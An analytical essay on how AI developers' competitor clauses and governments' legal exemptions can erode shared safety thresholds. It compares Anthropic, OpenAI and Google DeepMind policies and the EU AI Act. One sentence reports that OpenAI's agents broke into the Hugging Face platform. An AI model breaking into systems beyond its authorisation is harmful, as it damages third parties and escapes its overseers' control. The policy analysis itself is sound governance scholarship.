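# Claims of exception and the weakening of shared safety thresholds in AI development

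## What it means to claim an exception from a shared safety threshold

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy to let itself lower the safeguards on a dangerous model if another developer has built or released a similarly capable one without comparable protection. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 at least six developers had policies that explicitly or implicitly assess risk relative to competitors' models.

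A shared threshold is a level of capability, risk or resource use at which several actors have said that the same duty applies to all of them. Treaty limits on catching whales are shared thresholds and so, more loosely, are the points at which AI developers have promised to add safeguards or stop. An exception claim is an argument that a shared threshold should not bind the claimant because its circumstances are special. Drafters sometimes foresee such arguments and write an escape clause, which sets out when a party may depart from the rule. OpenAI's escape clause is a competitor clause, meaning that it depends on what rival developers do. An actor can claim an exception even when no clause provides for one, and an escape clause can go unused for years.

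Erosion is a fall in the protection a shared threshold gives in practice, whether or not its text changes. The open question is whether exception claims cause erosion and, if so, which institutions can contain those claims.

### How AI developers came to share thresholds

AI developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that match model capabilities to the safeguards they require. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse, limits on access, and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy). A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological,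 radiological or nuclear weapons. The wording appears in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of such policies by a research organisation that helped to invent them.

*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual framework structure as "if-then". If a model reaches the capability threshold, then the developer must assess whether the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough to train the model further or deploy it. A developer can claim an exception at either step, by arguing that its model has not really crossed the threshold, or by admitting that it has and arguing for weaker safeguards than the framework normally requires.

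When METR first compared these policies, in August 2024, it found three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies had published theirs before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each signatory promised to publish a framework, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to go ahead only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. In the extreme case, signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

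The UK government announced at the time that the frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each published a first framework in February 2025, the month of that summit. By March, METR (2025) had added nine new policies to its earlier three and noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, though some of these companies might have published anyway. METR's December 2025 edition still lists twelve policies, and Williams and colleagues count thirteen by including Shanghai AI Lab. Six of the original sixteen signatories are missing from both lists, including Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, IBM and Samsung.

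These thresholds are shared in the sense that the signatories have accepted the same duty, although no law made them sign and each company sets its own threshold. Each has declared, in the same words, that it will not go ahead beyond some point of severe risk. Because they made this declaration together, each has some reason to accept the disadvantages of keeping to it. Their thresholds also cover similar risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, every member's framework covers at least two of three domains: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. On biological weapons, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all ask, in different words, whether a model would give real help to someone with modest technical training. Governments wanted to go further, and in Seoul 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for advanced AI, according to the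 UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Even so, the thresholds are shared only in a limited sense. Signatories may let their approaches "evolve" so long as they publish their reasons, and they may withhold sensitive commercial information. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer slightly behind the leaders could say that they do not apply to it. Each signatory also judges for itself whether risk has stayed below the threshold. An exception is self-judged if the claimant alone decides whether its conditions are met, and reviewed if it takes effect, or stays in effect, only after someone else has examined it. Most exceptions available to AI developers today are self-judged. Six companies pledged at the White House in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but NPR's *This is how evaluators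 test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators who have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess.

### The vocabulary from international law

Lawyers and political scientists argued about exceptions, mostly about those involving the United States, long before AI developers had safety thresholds. In *American Exceptionalism and Human Rights*, Michael Ignatieff divides American conduct into three types.

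Exemptionalism means supporting an agreement on condition that it does not fully apply to oneself. For example, the United States joined the negotiations for the International Criminal Court and secured guarantees that its soldiers, diplomats and politicians would never come before the court. Applying a double standard means judging oneself and one's friends by more permissive criteria than one's enemies. Legal isolationism means refusing to give outside law any weight at home, as when American judges decline to consider foreign rulings on rights. These categories apply quite well to AI. A developer that signs a commitment but keeps an escape clause is practising exemptionalism. One that condemns a rival's weak safeguards while excusing its own applies a double standard, and one that recognises only its in-house policy comes close to isolationism.

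Ignatieff accepts some exemptions. Saudi Arabia and many other states have made reservations to human rights treaties, and he regards these as a concession needed to get countries to ratify at all. He objects when a state exempts itself from a core principle. The United States, for example, kept the right to execute people for crimes they committed as juveniles. He argues that if states may pick and choose on the right to life, the convention loses its claim to be universal. Harold Koh, a specialist in international law, was less satisfied with a three-part scheme of this kind. In his *Foreword on American Exceptionalism*, he says it groups some distinct things together and misses others, and he proposes four "faces" instead, ranked by how much blame each deserves. A distinctive national tradition of rights is at the mild end of his ranking, and double standards are at the other end as the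 most destructive.

### Six reasons that claimants give

Ignatieff and Koh classify what a state does. The reasons that claimants offer need a separate list, and six forms cover most of them.

1. Emergency: the danger is so great that the ordinary duty has to give way. In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments.
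2. Superior responsibility: "better that we lead than they". The United States, in Ignatieff's account, claimed world leadership on human rights while it resisted the rules it had helped to write. A developer would argue that a careful company must stay at the frontier, even with fewer safeguards, because a careless one would otherwise take its place.
3. Negligible contribution: the claimant's own share of the harm is too small to matter. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed for lower safeguards once another actor had passed a threshold without equivalent measures, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".
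4. Others do not comply: a duty that rivals ignore should not bind the claimant either. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, a line it removed that September.
5. The rule does not cover this case. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, came last in a safety ranking of July 2026 and replied that the ranking's framework does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.
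6. Unequal burden or national security: the same rule costs the claimant more than it costs others. During the negotiations on the land mines treaty the United States asked to keep its mines on the Korean Peninsula.

The third and fourth forms are easy to confuse, and Anthropic's clause combines them, but they lapse under different conditions. A developer that cites its rivals' non-compliance has to comply again once they do, whereas one whose contribution is negligible can keep saying so even when everyone else complies.

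### Telling a justified exception from special pleading

Some of these claims are surely sound. To identify many of the unsound ones, one can ask whether the claimant would accept the same reason from any actor in the same position. For example, a developer might weaken its safeguards because its own contribution to the total risk is small. If it would object when a rival of the same size gave that reason, it is engaging in special pleading.

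The idea goes back at least to Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant observes that when we break a duty, we still want the rule to hold generally, but "take the liberty of making an exception for ourselves", perhaps only this once. One of his examples is a man in need who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot. If everybody in distress did this, nobody would believe such promises, so his plan works only because other people keep the rule he is breaking. A developer that drops a burdensome safeguard is in a similar position, since it gains the most if its rivals keep theirs. Kant adds that such exceptions seem to us "insignificant and forced upon us", which fairly describes two grounds for claiming an exception, negligible contribution and emergency.

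An obvious limit of the test is that some differences between actors are real. Williams and colleagues point out that the risk of accidents, such as a model giving bad medical advice, probably grows with the number of people who use it. If so, a developer with ten thousand users is in a different position from one with half a billion and can consistently ask for lighter duties. The test shifts the argument to whether the difference exists and whether it matters.

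A claimant can also manipulate the test through the way it describes its own action. In the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how modern Kantians turn the test into a procedure, the first step is to identify the maxim, the principle on which the person proposes to act. If the maxim is described narrowly enough ("any developer with our safety record, our investors and our location may proceed"), only one actor will fit it. The best defence is probably to accept only differences that bear on the purpose of the threshold and that somebody else can check.

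A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safety threshold when a rival does. A developer can sincerely grant every other developer the same right, so its reason passes a consistency test, which rules out special pleading. But the resulting rule may still be unsafe, because if every developer holds that right, one defector may be enough to release them all. Kant sets a more demanding test by asking what would become of a practice if everyone acted on the maxim. A threshold that lapses for everyone as soon as one party ignores it may fare no better under that test than a borrower's false promise to repay.

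### Three routes of erosion

One actor's exception could weaken a threshold for others if they imitate it, either because it gives them an argument for their own exception or because compliance now puts them at a disadvantage. Williams and colleagues describe the fast version of this process as a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the ranking in which Mistral came last, concluded in that July 2026 edition that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The institute also feared that these changes would press other firms to lower their standards, as Min Na-ri reported in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026) for the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun.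 This fear is not evidence that exceptions spread, since the four companies may be copying each other or may all be responding to the same market. OpenAI rejects the description. One of its executives told British MPs that the company is "not racing to the bottom" and pointed to a model it had declined to release on safety grounds, as reported in LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

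A shift in the baseline can weaken a shared threshold even if no developer copies another's exception. Developers often assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline state of the world. OpenAI's threshold for help with known biological weapons uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Suppose instead that developers measure against whatever is already on the market, and that each may add at most an amount *d*. The tenth release can then stand 10*d* above the starting level, although all ten developers kept the rule. A fixed baseline would have limited every release to *d* above that level. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep". It also gives the counterargument that a fixed baseline can handicap a careful developer when others proceed with weaker safeguards.

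Habituation happens within a single organisation, even without rivals. Managers grant a waiver, nothing goes wrong, and the next waiver feels ordinary. But when disasters are rare, a run of safe outcomes is weak evidence of safety. If each waiver carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, ten in a row will pass without incident about 90% of the time, and by then staff may have stopped thinking of waivers as exceptions.

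These routes should leave different evidence. Under imitation, later claimants follow earlier ones and often cite them. If the baseline sinks, risk would rise while the written threshold stayed the same. With habituation, one organisation would grant waivers more often and discuss them less, even if its competitors changed nothing. Not all loosening is erosion, since a developer that learns it had overestimated a danger can relax the matching safeguard without losing real protection.

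No single kind of evidence about these exceptions is enough alone. Written rules show which exceptions developers and governments have allowed themselves, but not how often they use them. Analysis of the arguments can establish whether "our share is small" supports the conclusion people draw from it. Game theory identifies the conditions under which an escape clause stabilises or undermines an agreement. Statistics on treaties can test those predictions, but the test is complicated because states choose which treaties get such clauses. Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, such as whether people judge their own case more kindly than a stranger's, but the stakes in a laboratory are small. The conduct of AI developers is the most direct evidence but also the scarcest, and outsiders mostly have to take a company's stated reasons on trust. Investigators of accidents in spaceflight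 and medicine can trace, almost meeting by meeting, how people got used to departing from the rules, but they study these organisations because something went wrong. Treaty records cover decades and include both exceptions that states judge for themselves and exceptions that others review. They therefore come closest to allowing a comparison of institutional designs, but applying the results to AI models depends on an analogy with whales or refrigerants.

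## Company safety frameworks: the clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, contained an escape clause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It could make an exception only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic had to consult governments and be facing a catastrophe that AI itself would help to avert, and it would justify its decision publicly as far as it could. A rival's use of somewhat weaker misuse filters would not have come close to meeting these conditions.

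### Anthropic's footnote of 2024

Thirteen months later, in October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the emergency condition with a much more ordinary one. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival with weaker safeguards had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own share of the risk would then be small. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Governments had a part in the decision under the 2023 version, but version 2.0 let Anthropic decide alone and lobby afterwards.

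Few readers can have noticed the competitor clause. The changelog at the back of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the most notable changes of October 2024 under eleven headings, including a longer interval between evaluations, but it doesn't list the clause. In May 2025, the summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still included "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the commitment was unconditional.

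### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's first framework, a trial version of December 2023, had no competitor clause. If a model's risk was still "high" after safeguards, OpenAI could not deploy it, whatever its rivals had released. The revision of April 2025 added the exception and attached four conditions to it:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two upper grades, without comparable safeguards.
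2. It must judge that lowering its own requirement would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back that claim.

OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's footnote, which set no minimum for safeguards and no standard of proof. But OpenAI alone judges whether the first two conditions are met. Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's safeguards, so either OpenAI will seldom be able to use the clause or "rigorously" will come to mean something looser. The second condition depends on whether one more poorly protected model adds little to the total danger, which is a separate question.

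The floor in the fourth condition requires a developer that cites a rival to keep its own safeguards above that rival's. Suppose that every leading developer adopts OpenAI's clause, and one outsider releases a dangerous model with almost no protection. The floor would allow each leading developer to lower its safeguards to just above the outsider's level. They couldn't then cite one another to justify going lower. The floor therefore prevents an endless spiral, but it still permits one large drop, whose size depends on the least careful company in the market.

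It is unclear whether the clause will survive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a new framework was coming. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI's unreleased model Astra was nearing the Critical grade for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that grade under the company's existing framework. In late September, OpenAI described a new practice of producing structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement-learning run continues, and said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

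By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before it could be released to the public. OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the April 2025 text, so the four conditions remain the last published wording. The new practice looks stricter because a safety case is an argument only about how dangerous a model is. But a developer could still bring in a competitor clause by including "our rivals already offer this" among the safety case's premises.

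### Rivals in the definition of the threshold

For a few months in 2025, Google DeepMind went further than OpenAI, because its adoption of its whole protocol might depend on what others did. It also presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole. That September it dropped the dependence on others, which counts against any theory that exceptions only accumulate.

The first frameworks of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft take competitors into account less directly, through their definitions of a dangerous capability. A model reaches Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only if it gives material help beyond other publicly available research or tools. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Microsoft weighs the help a model gives beyond what is currently available, including from models that anyone can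 download.

With wording like this, a developer never needs to claim an exception. If a rival releases a model that gives the same help, the help is no longer unique, and a model that would have crossed the threshold last year may fall short of it today. The developer has nothing to announce and no conditions to meet, so OpenAI's explicit clause is more transparent in this respect. Such baselines do have a sensible purpose, which is to avoid restricting a model for repeating what is in a library book. But risk creep begins when the baseline includes other companies' unguarded models.

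Williams and colleagues counted at least six developers with either kind of wording, and the number has probably not fallen since October 2025. OpenAI is not known to have replaced its clause, and Anthropic has made its duties depend more on its rivals.

### Version 3 turns the default round

Before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the duty to hold back applied unless a rival's conduct released Anthropic from it. The duty now applies only if Anthropic can establish certain facts about its rivals.

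Anthropic's framework has two columns for each capability threshold. The first lists the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever anyone else does. The second lists recommendations for the whole industry, which the company believes would keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

At the lower thresholds, Anthropic's own commitments nearly match what it recommends for the whole industry. On chemical and biological weapons of known types, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and it expects to meet the industry standard continuously. The two differ at the highest threshold, where AI systems automate research or dramatically speed it up. There, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody,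 not even a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, up to the chief executive. Anthropic's own plans at this threshold are mostly projects, and a company could finish all of them and still be unable to make that argument. The projects are: unconventional research on security, logs of all critical development work with AI systems to analyse them, systematic tests of the model's behaviour, and better in-house attempts to break its filters.

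Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", restores some of the old duty in particular situations. The wording in version 3.4, of July 2026, has three scenarios:

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
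- Competitors are careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- A competitor has found a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It must make a significant effort to catch up, but need not delay.

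Anthropic has no duty to delay if even one rival has a highly capable model and poor safeguards, because neither of the first two scenarios then applies. Nor do they apply if Anthropic knows too little about its rivals, since the first scenario requires clear evidence and the second requires strong evidence. Appendix A therefore lets Anthropic proceed when it is in doubt about a rival, whereas the 2024 footnote kept its safeguards in place. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in and will have to use its judgement. It also says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, a freedom it spelled out in version 3.1 after readers found the first wording unclear.

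Anthropic reserves the term "highly capable" for models that it concludes have crossed the automated-research threshold. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, but could not do the work of AI researchers, would therefore trigger neither of the first two scenarios. Models cross the research threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, and in a doubled year it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

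Anthropic has adjusted this definition twice since February. In July it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Its reason is that the threshold should mark the onset of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. That reason is fair, but Anthropic is still revising a definition on which its own duties depend.

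One part of version 3 is stricter than anything before it. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is relatively small, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy cannot approve the decision alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees set up to hold the company to its mission, must both agree. This is closer to a reviewed exception than the footnote was, although both reviewers are part of Anthropic's own governance. Outside experts may comment, and in some cases Anthropic must ask them to, but they have 30 days to do so and cannot block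 the decision.

| Clause | Trigger | Who judges | Evidence required | Publicity | Floor | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Reckless actor about to cause global catastrophe | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | A compelling case | Case made public as far as possible | None | None stated |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | None specified | Acknowledges overall risk and lobbies for regulation | None | None stated |
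| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | Others in the field do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind | None specified | None specified | None | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Rival builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Rigorous confirmation; no meaningful rise in overall risk | Public acknowledgement | More protective than the rival | None stated |
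| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on its small share | Board and Trust, if the comparison plays a major role | Comparison with competitors; analysis of benefits | Risk Report, with redactions | The company's own plans | None, but a new report every three to six months |

The last column is the weakest. None of these clauses obliges a developer to restore its safeguards once the rival has improved.

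### The argument over version 3

Anthropic's main defence is that developers face a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all of them do. It argues that if one developer paused development to build safeguards while the others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

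The argument has force, but Anthropic overstates how much its policy changed. It says that its previous policy committed it to safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but the footnote of October 2024 already let it lower them in response to what other developers did. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* also overstated the change. It presented it as new that the company would not stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one, though Anthropic had been free to lower its safeguards in much the same situation for sixteen months. Version 3 removed the need to point to a rival that had actually passed a threshold without safeguards, or was about to.

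The second defence is honesty about constraints. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes from inside Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments an error and maintains that aspirational goals work better. Mowshowitz, one of the rewrite's sharpest critics, credits the company with announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he holds that it still broke them, that people had relied on them when making important decisions, and that trust between laboratories, and between laboratories and governments, will now be harder to build.

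In a second post two days later, Mowshowitz called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argued that Anthropic can change it at any time, so its value depends entirely on whether one trusts Anthropic. He also saw a tension between the two columns, because if the recommendations are what it would take to keep the world safe, a developer that does less is doing too little by Anthropic's own account.

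Critics fear that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse not to make the commitment either. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this, because its strategy depends on other companies following its example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's responsible practices attract staff and customers until others copy them. If restraint spreads that way, loosening probably would too. The retreat may also give legislators a weaker model for future laws. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws came before version 3.

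So far the published texts contain little sign of such a spread. OpenAI's rewrite, the next big one, followed a security disaster and seems to be heading towards stricter checks.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise once doing so seriously hurt the company. If it would have dropped the promise, version 3 removed a false assurance and did some damage to the company's reputation; otherwise, it removed a real constraint. Nobody can settle this from the text, and Anthropic changed the rule before a situation arose that would have tested it.

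### A threshold that costs less to admit

A third argument for version 3 is that it removes a motive for self-deception. A developer that must stop when its model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Under the new policy, the developer has less to lose by admitting that it has. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the old research threshold, but warned that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

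*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. In the version of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

METR, an outside evaluator, had already written in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

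This fits the argument about incentives, but there are other explanations. The admission appeared in a prospectus, and a company that leaves a known risk out of a prospectus risks being sued. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The admission is also less significant if it has few consequences. Crossing the threshold does make outside review compulsory for heavily redacted reports, and the company's plans for that threshold then apply. It is less clear whether the stronger duty, to delay while in the lead, applies. That duty requires a highly capable model to exist or be imminent, and Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming any model. The technical report on its newest release, dated the day before, concluded that this model had not met the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications".

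Version 3.4 still appeared to be the policy in force in mid-November. Earlier that month, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%.

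Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate, and nearly all failed to specify the capabilities at which it would pause development. OpenAI's second condition forbids a meaningful increase in overall risk, but without a number for tolerable risk, there is no standard for judging whether an increase is meaningful. A company that hasn't said when it would pause also has little need to claim an exception to keep developing.

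The study appeared in December 2025, before version 3, and it graded companies on what they had written. Their conduct can be looser or stricter than the text. In late November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to improve their successors, and postponed training its next frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei describes the company's recent voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, it can drop them without amending its policy. Changing the policy is not much harder. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose an amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust.

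## AI laws: the exceptions governments write for themselves and others

A safety threshold set in law ought to be harder to loosen than one in a company policy, because a chief executive cannot rewrite a statute. But legislators put exceptions into their AI laws from the start, and the broadest ones cover the work of their countries' armies and intelligence services.

### Military and national security uses

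The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, and places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this summer's amendments did not change the clause.

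Nobody has to approve this exclusion, because the article names no authority to confirm a system's purpose. It also requires no public notice and sets no end date. The main limit is the word "exclusively", since a system that police also use against ordinary crime would not qualify. The preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, bases the military exclusion on the division of powers in the EU treaties and on the view that public international law is the better framework for defence. This argument about who should regulate military AI would be more persuasive if international law already contained comparable duties.

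The exclusion may be narrower than it looks. Negotiators settled it in the final stage of talks, and national security is hard to separate from public security, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in cases about bulk telephone data, that a government does not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A court could therefore review a state's own decision that the exception applies.

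Article 2(3) excludes AI *systems*, whereas the exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models". A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe therefore seems to keep its duties for that model even if an army is among the customers.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, also excludes national defence entirely, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. The national security exemption, unlike the one for defence, comes with the understanding that the activities will respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. No outside body has to agree that an activity qualifies for either exemption.

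### Exceptions that somebody has to grant

Article 46 of the AI Act deals with emergencies, and its drafters were much more careful. A high-risk system normally needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone may sell or use it. A member state can let a system in early by the following steps:

1. The applicant sends a justified request to the national market surveillance authority. It must cite exceptional reasons of public security, or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets.
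2. The authority may agree only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. Its authorisation is valid in that country alone, for a limited period, while the full assessment goes ahead.
3. The authority informs the European Commission and the other member states, leaving out sensitive police data.
4. They have 15 days to object. If nobody does, the authorisation stands. If somebody does, the Commission consults the member state and decides, and the authority must withdraw an authorisation that the Commission finds unjustified.

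In an urgent case, police and civil protection services may start using the system and apply for authorisation during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

The applicant does not have to wait for full proof of safety but must still meet the requirements. The article provides for two reviewers, a time limit and a penalty for guessing wrong. It is untested because the duties it suspends have not yet taken effect.

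American federal agencies have looser rules. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or be an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The officer tracks the waivers and reports them to OMB.

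The first ground for a waiver protects the public in the occasional case where a safeguard would do harm. The second protects the agency's operations. The official who decides whether it applies works for the agency that wants the waiver and is also responsible for promoting that agency's use of AI. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

### Comparisons with other models

The reasoning behind company competitor clauses has entered public regulation through the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) treats the theft of a model differently from its misuse.

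Developers must protect their models from theft by outsiders and insiders. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is easy to defend, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The comparison is also narrower than OpenAI's competitor clause, because a rival's closed model does not count, even if it is badly guarded. However, the downloadable model need not be safe, and the developer makes the comparison itself. The exemption also covers more models whenever somebody releases a stronger open model, without any amendment. The drafters did not define "inferior" capabilities, so it is unclear whether a model that is weaker overall but better at virology is exempt.

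Google DeepMind's framework has a broader version of this exemption. Williams and colleagues point out that even after deleting its line about rivals' protocols, the company may lower its security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of "publicly available models that have weaker security". Those models need not be downloadable. The framework therefore still relies on comparisons with competitors more than the deletion suggests.

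The Code contains no exemption of this kind for misuse and accidents. A developer must define measurable tiers of risk, add a safety margin, and proceed only if it finds the risks from its model acceptable. Williams and colleagues, who include one of the Code's vice-chairs, consider it unclear whether a developer can count a danger as acceptable because a rival's model already poses it. Some of the Code's wording helps a developer argue that it can. The Code suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market as part of the risk analysis, and it describes the danger of biological and chemical weapons partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", without giving a baseline for "lowering".

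The stricter reading is probably the better one. The Code has an explicit exemption for security but none in the safety commitments just before it, and its test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, not whether the model makes matters worse. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to match the Code and California's law, but kept its Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, as the foundation of its approach. On the stricter reading, OpenAI could not rely on that clause for a model it sells in Europe and still follow the Code.

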